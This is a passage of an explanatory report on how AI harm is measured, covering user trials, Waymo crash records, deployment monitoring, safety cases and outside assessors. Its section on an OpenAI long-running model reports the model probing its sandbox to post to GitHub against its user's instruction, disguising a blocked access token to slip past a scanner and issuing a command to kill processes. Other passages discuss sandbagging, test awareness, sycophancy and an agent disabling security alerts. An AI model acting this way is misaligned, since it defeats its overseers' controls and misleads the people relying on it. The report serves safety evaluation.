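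On one task, 68.8% of the people with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. But people dropped out after they were randomly assigned to groups, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the measured outcome. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models came to think the models helped less.

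*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power. Such detail was useful in Hong and colleagues' trial, where step-by-step records showed progress that the completion rate missed. But without the comparison group, nobody would have known that some novices could finish the sequence using only the internet.

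### Overstated benefit and overstated danger

In both the chatbot trial and the laboratory trial, the models had done well on tests of the relevant knowledge, but the people using them did not clearly outperform those without them. The tests of medical knowledge therefore overstated the benefit to patients. The laboratory result suggests that tests also overstated the danger of models helping would-be attackers, at least for novices in 2025.

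The evidence for the two conclusions isn't equally strong. People with chatbots did worse than the control group at naming conditions, by a margin that chance can't easily explain. The main result of the laboratory trial, however, doesn't rule out a large increase in danger.

Evaluators also cannot reduce a model's test scores by a standard amount to account for how well people use it. At Penda, coaching and faster software increased the tool's effect within weeks. Experts can often recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, so they may get much more out of a model than novices do. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. A developer's argument that a knowledgeable model is safe because people use it clumsily becomes weaker as people get more practice.

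### Showing that a system does no more harm

A small trial, like a small test set, can easily miss a real difference. People often take a finding of no significant difference to mean that the two groups did equally well, which is a serious mistake when the claim is about safety.

A non-inferiority trial avoids this problem. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would accept. They can claim that the new system is no worse only if the whole interval for the difference lies below that margin. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports such a trial of a decision aid for Tanzanian children with fever, with a margin of three percentage points. Clinical failure occurred in 2.3% of children with the new aid and 4.1% with an older one. The difference was −1.7 points (95% interval −3.0 to −0.5), so the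 new aid met the margin and was also better than the older one. The trial also shows that a decision aid can change what happens to patients, although some of the improvement may have come from the on-the-spot tests supplied with the software.

Agweyu and colleagues did not set a margin. Their adjusted estimate for treatment failure ranges from 13 fewer to one more per 1,000 patients, which would have met a margin of, say, five per 1,000 if they had chosen it beforehand. The result for death or hospitalisation is much less certain. The odds with the tool could be from 70% lower to 94% higher, and the upper end would mean about three more events per 1,000 patients. They describe the tool's assistance as safe in the abstract, but caution in the discussion that the lack of a difference should not be taken as evidence of equal safety.

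### Rare harms, other people and newer models

Trials with people are usually too small to measure rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Both trials were also too short to show how years of using such a tool would affect clinicians' skills. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its responses, which suggests that they were learning from it. But Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians who rely on such a tool for years will lose some of their skill.

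Results may not apply to people or settings unlike those studied. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and digital records, so the tool might help more in a clinic with lower standards, or less in one with slow computers. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them with people, a problem an expert raises in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Bean and colleagues' results appeared about 16 months after they finished collecting data, Agweyu and colleagues' after 11 months and Hong and colleagues' after six. Participants in the laboratory trial received new models partway through.

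Some trial designs are quicker. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each worked on written cases with and without AI. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between the groups, so the trial needs fewer participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and coding tasks, which is much easier to arrange than eight weeks in a laboratory but leaves out the practical work. Simulated users would be faster still, but Bean and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on them.

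Few trials published in 2026 used models that were current when the results came out. One exception is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It compared an unreleased frontier model with internet access, using 527 teams of non-experts in three groups. As of early October 2026, no known randomised trial of a 2026 model had measured patients' health or novices' success in a laboratory.

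The same problem arises whenever a developer updates a product after a trial. Penda can switch AI Consult to a different model without redesigning the tool. A newer model might well give better advice, but it might also give longer or more frequent warnings that clinicians learn to ignore. Both existing trials used GPT-4o, so they can't show which would happen.

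## Records of deployed systems

A service used a million times a day handles more conversations in an hour than most trials with people do in total, and its records cover the system people actually use. When harm is visible in those records, researchers don't have to infer it from tests.

### What a record needs

To calculate a harm rate, an analyst needs a count of uses, a definition of harm and a way of detecting it. To judge whether the rate is high, they also need a fair comparison. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes the count of uses and the definition of harm in its questions. One is how many incidents involving injury or property damage automated vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

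Incident counts can mislead without a measure of how much the systems were used. The framework counts 537 autonomous vehicle incidents in federal records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but the rate per mile may well have fallen, because Waymo, the largest operator, drove about three times as far in 2025 as in 2024. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), 170.7 million a year later. The comparison is rough, because the incident counts cover all companies while the mileage is only Waymo's, and because regulators raised the reporting threshold in June 2025.

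Detection matters just as much, since what an analyst sees is

reported harm rate = true harm rate × share noticed × share of those reported.

Drivers in the United States fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If human drivers and driverless cars each had three injury crashes per million miles, but human drivers reported only two while companies reported all three, the recorded rate would be 50% higher for driverless cars.

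### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis have the best-developed safety record of any deployed AI system. The company's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. They took the mileage from Waymo and the crash data from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

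The human benchmark used police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. It also allowed for crashes that drivers had not reported. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury or worse. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Those causing injury were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common, although for the rarer types this is weak evidence of no increase.

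An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), corrected for reporting differences by removing the trivial crashes that companies report, rather than adding the crashes that people don't report. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body that car insurers fund, and have submitted their preprint to a journal. They read the companies' descriptions and kept the incidents that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 159 of the 736 eligible incidents across all companies, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver.

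Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles in four metropolitan areas between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
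| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Waymo car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another vehicle runs into the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 (no interval given) |

The overall result is solid, but several rows are based on only a few crashes. Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injury crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with the wide interval here. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the reduction.

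Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. If crashes of empty cars had been as likely to hurt someone as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of about 75%. Both figures include crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

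Operating conditions don't match exactly either. Waymo had 48% of its crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to compare crash rates on those roads alone. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a system that beats it is safer than people's current driving but may still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

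Insurance claims offer a partial check on a company's own records, because someone with a damaged car has a reason to file a claim regardless of what the company reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study, also published by Waymo, that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles than for the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

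No other operator publishes the mileage needed for such rates. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people might have reported, but nobody can tell whether its crash rate was high without its mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage. The crash reports also depend on what operators disclose. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

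In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data are missing. This comparison can include every company but can't show who crashes more often. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was only 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes. Jang also shows that the federal files can easily mislead, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of severity therefore makes severe reversing crashes look ten times as common as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the severe category.

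Operators' wording can bias a language model too. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A model that read the operators' descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

### Whether anyone can compare deaths yet

Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have none about a third of the time by chance. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate of six per 100 million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate.

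Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring its upper bound down to the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated a higher figure, 275 million miles, because they counted deaths on all roads, whereas the human rate used here counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on ordinary city streets. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Average drivers would have been involved in four or five fatal crashes over that distance. A single fatal crash involving a Waymo vehicle, even if another driver had hit a stopped robotaxi, would push the upper bound back above the human rate.

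Waymo claims its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 50. The figures cover 220 million miles in five cities up to March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). They are strong evidence about serious injuries and deaths combined, but they don't show the rate of deaths alone.

CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving autonomous vehicles safe across many environments will take billions of miles. That is reasonable for deaths and for places unlike those where the cars drive today, but too pessimistic for injuries in cities that Waymo already serves. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. Typical drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 serious or fatal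 crashes over that distance.

### What most language-model systems lack

Records of deployed systems show less about harm from chatbots than about harm from cars. A car's odometer records how far it has been driven, a crash leaves visible damage, and a robotaxi stays within a mapped area. A chatbot company can count messages, but it rarely learns what its users did next. If a city's urgent-care chatbot tells a woman to wait until Monday and she dies on Sunday, the conversation may look harmless, and her family may not know it took place. A general chatbot also isn't limited to a fixed set of topics, so someone can ask for a recipe and then ask about chest pain.

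Chatbots are also harder than robotaxis to compare with what people would do without them. A passenger who doesn't take a robotaxi will usually go by another car, while someone without a chatbot might phone a nurse, search the web or do nothing.

A narrow deployment could supply much of the missing information. With users' permission, the city could link conversations to hospital records and count the people who were admitted as emergencies within three days of the chatbot telling them to wait. It could compare them with callers to the existing telephone line, adjusting for how ill each group was. The count would miss people who died at home or went to a hospital outside the scheme, but the city could still calculate a rate and track it over time.

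### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the favourable results.

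OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured users' approval, which helps explain why it did not detect the problem. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that users were approving of some bad advice.

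OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It later promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to give more weight to testers' impressions and to build evaluations for sycophancy.

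Public use therefore exposed in a weekend a problem that the tests had missed. But the account doesn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice, so readers can't calculate a harm rate from it. The flattery was also blatant enough that users complained, and a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in service for months.

### A model that kept trying

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Only OpenAI's staff had access to the model at the time. During limited, monitored use, it did things that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

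In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to the company's Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, so their good behaviour had depended partly on a lack of persistence. Tests with shorter tasks gave the new model less opportunity to show its greater persistence.

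In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. A monitor that examined each action separately might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI checked these safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

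OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. It also says that improving on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That would be valuable evidence that the tests predict behaviour in deployment, but OpenAI gives no rates for either claim. Some of the severity ratings also seem to depend on luck. In one case rated low-severity, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out.

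Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. thezvi praises the company for pausing and publishing but objects that it mostly learned to catch the model's attempts to break rules, rather than making the model less willing to break them. He also notes that most of the model's known escapes were to report finished work, which is how people found out about them. An escape for another purpose might have gone unnoticed.

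Tests based on incidents become weaker evidence once a developer trains a model on them, because the model may learn those cases without behaving differently in others. A developer can guard against this by keeping some incidents out of training and tracking new incidents after the next release.

Developers can also make a rough estimate of how much they have yet to see. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula in statistics, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

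(kinds of incident seen exactly once) / (all incidents seen).

If a developer has recorded 40 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, about 30% of the next incidents will be of kinds it has no test for. This estimate assumes that the system and its uses stay the same, and it covers only incidents that the monitors can detect.

### How monitoring can mislead

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the monitor flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so the raw number of flags is a poor measure of harm. People can correct for this by reviewing the flagged conversations, but finding the ten harmful ones that the monitor missed is much harder. They are among about 990,000 unflagged conversations, and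 a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them.

The record of a deployed system reflects its safeguards as well as its model. If a monitor pauses an agent before it deletes a customer's files, no harm occurs, and the record correctly shows a safer system. But it doesn't show what the model would have done with a weaker monitor, which matters to a buyer who plans to use different safeguards. Similarly, Waymo's cars can call on remote human assistants, so their crash rate describes the cars and the assistants together. Logging every attempt and intervention, as well as every completed harm, preserves some of the lost information.

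A system's users and software also change over time. A chatbot's early users may be enthusiasts who check its answers, while later users may trust it more. Waymo's mileage combines several years of software versions, so a good average could hide a bad recent update. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would need roughly 30 million miles to detect the change reliably, which would take about three months at the fleet's average pace in 2025.

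### Systems that change after the test

Most deployed language models are frozen, meaning that conversations with users don't change their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers continual learning, in which the weights keep changing as people use the model. The deployed model then gradually becomes less like the version that evaluators tested.

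Its example is a coding assistant that passes a test for refusing to write malware. After release, some users object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may come to refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it or intended the change. What it learned from safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new learning can overwrite it. Continuous testing only partly solves this, because the assistant might learn from the tests how to pass them.

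The initiative suggests logging what a system learns and retesting it whenever it drifts too far from the version that evaluators approved. Measuring drift from the approved version would keep small increases in harm from accumulating past the limit. If a rule instead allowed each weekly update to raise the harm rate by up to 5% over the previous week, the rate could be more than three and a half times as high after six months without any update breaking the rule. Developers still need a measure of drift that tracks harm, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

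Researchers might also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update. The tools for that are immature. The initiative thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for leading models.

Chatbots that store notes about their users are already common. Storing notes doesn't change a model's weights, and the initiative treats this as a much easier problem because someone can delete a harmful note. But stored notes can still make a test out of date. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that the chatbot's memories of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss these cases. Evaluators can load the system with realistic histories before testing, which is easier than predicting what a model will learn.

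### Starting small

If some failures appear only in use, a developer can release a system to a few people, watch closely and expand access only while the results stay good. OpenAI defends its handling of the long-running model this way, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A limited release also produces evidence that replayed conversations can't provide, because users respond to what the new system does.

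By the rule of three, the harm rate after n uses without harm could still be as high as about 3/n. If the next stage is g times as large, the expected number of harmful events is at most about

(3/n) × (g × n) = 3g.

A developer who doubles the number of uses at each stage therefore accepts the possibility of about six harmful events in the next stage, and one who expands tenfold accepts the possibility of about 30. These figures depend on the rate of expansion, not on the size of the first stage.

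The bound holds only if harm is detected before the next stage begins and the first users resemble the later ones. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was also a small, monitored release, but it led to a full release because nobody was measuring the harm. Staff at an AI company may also use a model very differently from a lonely teenager. Six wrong refunds may be tolerable, but a single harmful event could be too many if the agent controls a power station.

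Withdrawing a system doesn't always undo its effects. OpenAI quickly removed its model's submission from the contest, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That did little harm, but stolen passwords or instructions for a weapon would spread just as easily.

Even with few users, a system can harm people who never agreed to the risk. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators are now examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Delaying deployment also harms people if the system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, though nobody could have known that when it deployed its first cars.

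## When the combined evidence can be trusted

No single kind of evidence supports every step of the argument from good test results to low harm, so anyone who relies on that conclusion has to combine several kinds.

Engineers in safety-critical industries combine evidence in a safety case. They state a claim about a system in a particular use, divide it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and write down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. A reviewer can then accept every test result and still reject the conclusion because an assumption is wrong.

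### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In simplified form, the argument they reviewed runs:

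1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own position as an AI system that people test and oversee.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

For step 1, DeepMind cited earlier research and compared models with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. For step 2, it relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. This approach does not require proving that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

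The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. Each first read it alone and noted doubts, so that nobody just adopted a colleague's view. The team then worked out what the case covered, made its own list of routes to severe harm, and went through the argument looking for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a step). It also built counter-cases, which argue that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

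Some defeaters concern scope. The main claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the supporting argument is about scheming. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

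The reviewers challenged step 1 with two cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a bad software release sent four million orders in 45 minutes. These cases count against the headline claim and DeepMind's confidence in ordinary oversight. They are weaker evidence about scheming, since both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold.

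### What the tests could not support

The case against DeepMind's use of evaluations challenges step 2. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

The tests also record what a model does, which can differ from what it knows. A model that understood the configuration file and chose to leave it alone would get the same score as one that never noticed it. Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, would cause a similar error, and DeepMind gave no argument for ruling it out. It probably takes less skill than hiding evidence of one's actions, so poor results on that harder task don't exclude it.

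Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show these behaviours on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that the model lacks the abilities in deployment. The reviewers didn't assign probabilities to these claims because the tests overlap and the numbers would have been highly subjective.

DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the difficulties in its paper, including sandbagging, awareness of tests, small and noisy human comparison groups, and the possibility that companies will oversee AI less strictly than staff. It still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors over about four months. According to the reviewers, DeepMind deliberately worded the headline claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model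 was scheming. The company clarified that claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers argue that behavioural tests of black-box models, whose inner workings testers can't inspect, "cannot on their own provide the level of assurance" that a high-stakes deployment needs. This is their most general objection, and it applies to other developers too. They would also want evidence about how the company controls updates, protects its testing software from the model under test, and resists commercial pressure to weaken safeguards.

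How much this objection matters depends on what the case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment that could do severe harm, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on release or had published it as research. As research, it gives useful evidence about what one model could do in 2025, and DeepMind released the tests for others to use.

### When different sources add strength

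DeepMind's argument may have a smaller safety margin than it appears to. A model would need both abilities to do harm, but one that was sandbagging could fail both sets of tests on purpose, so both lines of evidence could be wrong at once.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a shared flaw matters. Suppose fixed tests miss 40% of faulty systems, audits miss 30%, and replays of real conversations miss 20%. If the misses are independent, all three methods miss

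0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%

of faulty systems. Now suppose that one faulty system in ten recognises all three as tests and behaves well in each. If every method keeps the same overall miss rate, and the misses are independent among the other nine systems, all three methods miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3 × 2/9 × 1/9) ≈ 10.7%.

Checking the methods separately can't reveal this difference. Adding a fourth test that the same systems recognise can't bring the figure below 10%. Evidence that doesn't depend on how a system behaves under test, such as hospital admissions, might bring it lower.

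OpenAI compares three ways of measuring whether models behave as intended and argues that together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone. The table is based on OpenAI's account, except for the last cell, which follows from the fact that auditors create the situations they test.

| Method | Main use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Tracking known faults from one model to the next | Faults that nobody has written a test for, and behaviour that changes under test |
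| Observation of training and real use | Finding out what models do on a wide range of actual tasks | Rare failures, failures that monitors don't detect, and actions that safeguards block |
| Adversarial auditing | Provoking failures that are rare or too dangerous to wait for | How often the failures happen in ordinary use |

The methods are most useful together when one makes up for a weakness in another. In one case, a user told an agent in real use not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few people would have thought to test for that misunderstanding before seeing it happen.

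Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which can affect the results of fixed tests, audits and replayed conversations. OpenAI warns that a scenario that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Observing real use largely avoids this problem, but if the same language model grades the tests, the audits and the live traffic, anything it overlooks will be missing from all three sets of results.

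Sources can also agree because they all leave out the same harm. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in both OpenAI's offline tests and its trial with users, but neither measured sycophancy. Agreement between Waymo's crash reports and insurance claims is more informative because they rely on different people, who report for different reasons. Before counting two sources as separate support, a reviewer should consider what fault could go undetected in both, then look for evidence that would reveal it.

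### Conditions for trust

The conditions in the table are for someone who will rely on a claim that harm in deployment is below a stated level. A team that only wants to know whether an update broke its refund tool needs to meet fewer of them.

| Condition | Reason | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and its threshold are fixed before testing | People can otherwise choose a threshold that the results happen to meet | The report says "safe" without a number, or the number changed afterwards |
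| The report gives exact counts and intervals | A percentage alone doesn't show how much chance could have affected it | "99% safe", with no number of trials |
| Evaluators test the system that people will use | Tools, filters and memory affect behaviour | The tests covered only the bare model |
| The developer and the model have not seen the test items | Memorised answers and training on the test can raise scores | Scores fall sharply on new items |
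| The method detects faults in a positive control | An empty search means little if the search misses known faults | The report gives no detection rate |
| Someone checks the results against real use | Premise 5 needs evidence of its own | Forecasts don't match live rates, or nobody measures live rates |
| Independent evaluators have adequate access | The developer benefits from good results and controls the evidence | The developer picks the questions, the interviewees and what the evaluators may publish |
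| Evaluators retest after changes named in advance | Old results describe the old system | The model or its users have changed, but the safety claim has not |
| A bad result can stop release | The evaluation can't prevent harm if nobody acts on it | The launch date is settled before the results arrive |

An adequate report needs more than exact counts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats an agent benchmark result as incomplete unless it includes figures on how well graders agree, evidence that simulated users or surroundings resemble real ones, and a reason for choosing the metric. The wording of the claim also matters. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to OpenAI using scores on simulated everyday tasks to infer that a model is better aligned, and asks the company to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means.

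A case needs a list of changes that require retesting, even if it also has a time limit. DeepMind's case was meant to last about four months, but during that time developers are trying to improve planning and understanding of context, which also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues would reopen a case after a model update, a jump in ability, a change in who uses the system, or new information about threats. They would also collect near misses, which can show that a case is weakening before anyone gets hurt.

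Some evidence suggests that bad results can stop a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or use, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's training guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Outsiders can judge whether a company applies such thresholds consistently only if it publishes them in advance.

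### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The EU AI Act requires developers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them but leaves most of these conditions open. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Article 55, which requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and finds little guidance in the Act on what such an evaluation should involve. Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

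The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company's separate Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A buyer should therefore ask which framework contains a given safeguard, because a company can usually drop a voluntary safeguard more easily than one it uses to meet a legal duty.

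OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators are mostly promises. In September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.

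| Assessor | What it will examine | A stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
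| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These projects meet some of the conditions better than an ordinary outside test would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims set in advance, and can query unreleased models and examine training data. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, a question of construct validity.

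Independence is more doubtful. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

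Under the publication rules, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before a report is published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report would help attackers, but without a deadline, buyers might not learn about a fault until it is too late to affect their decision.

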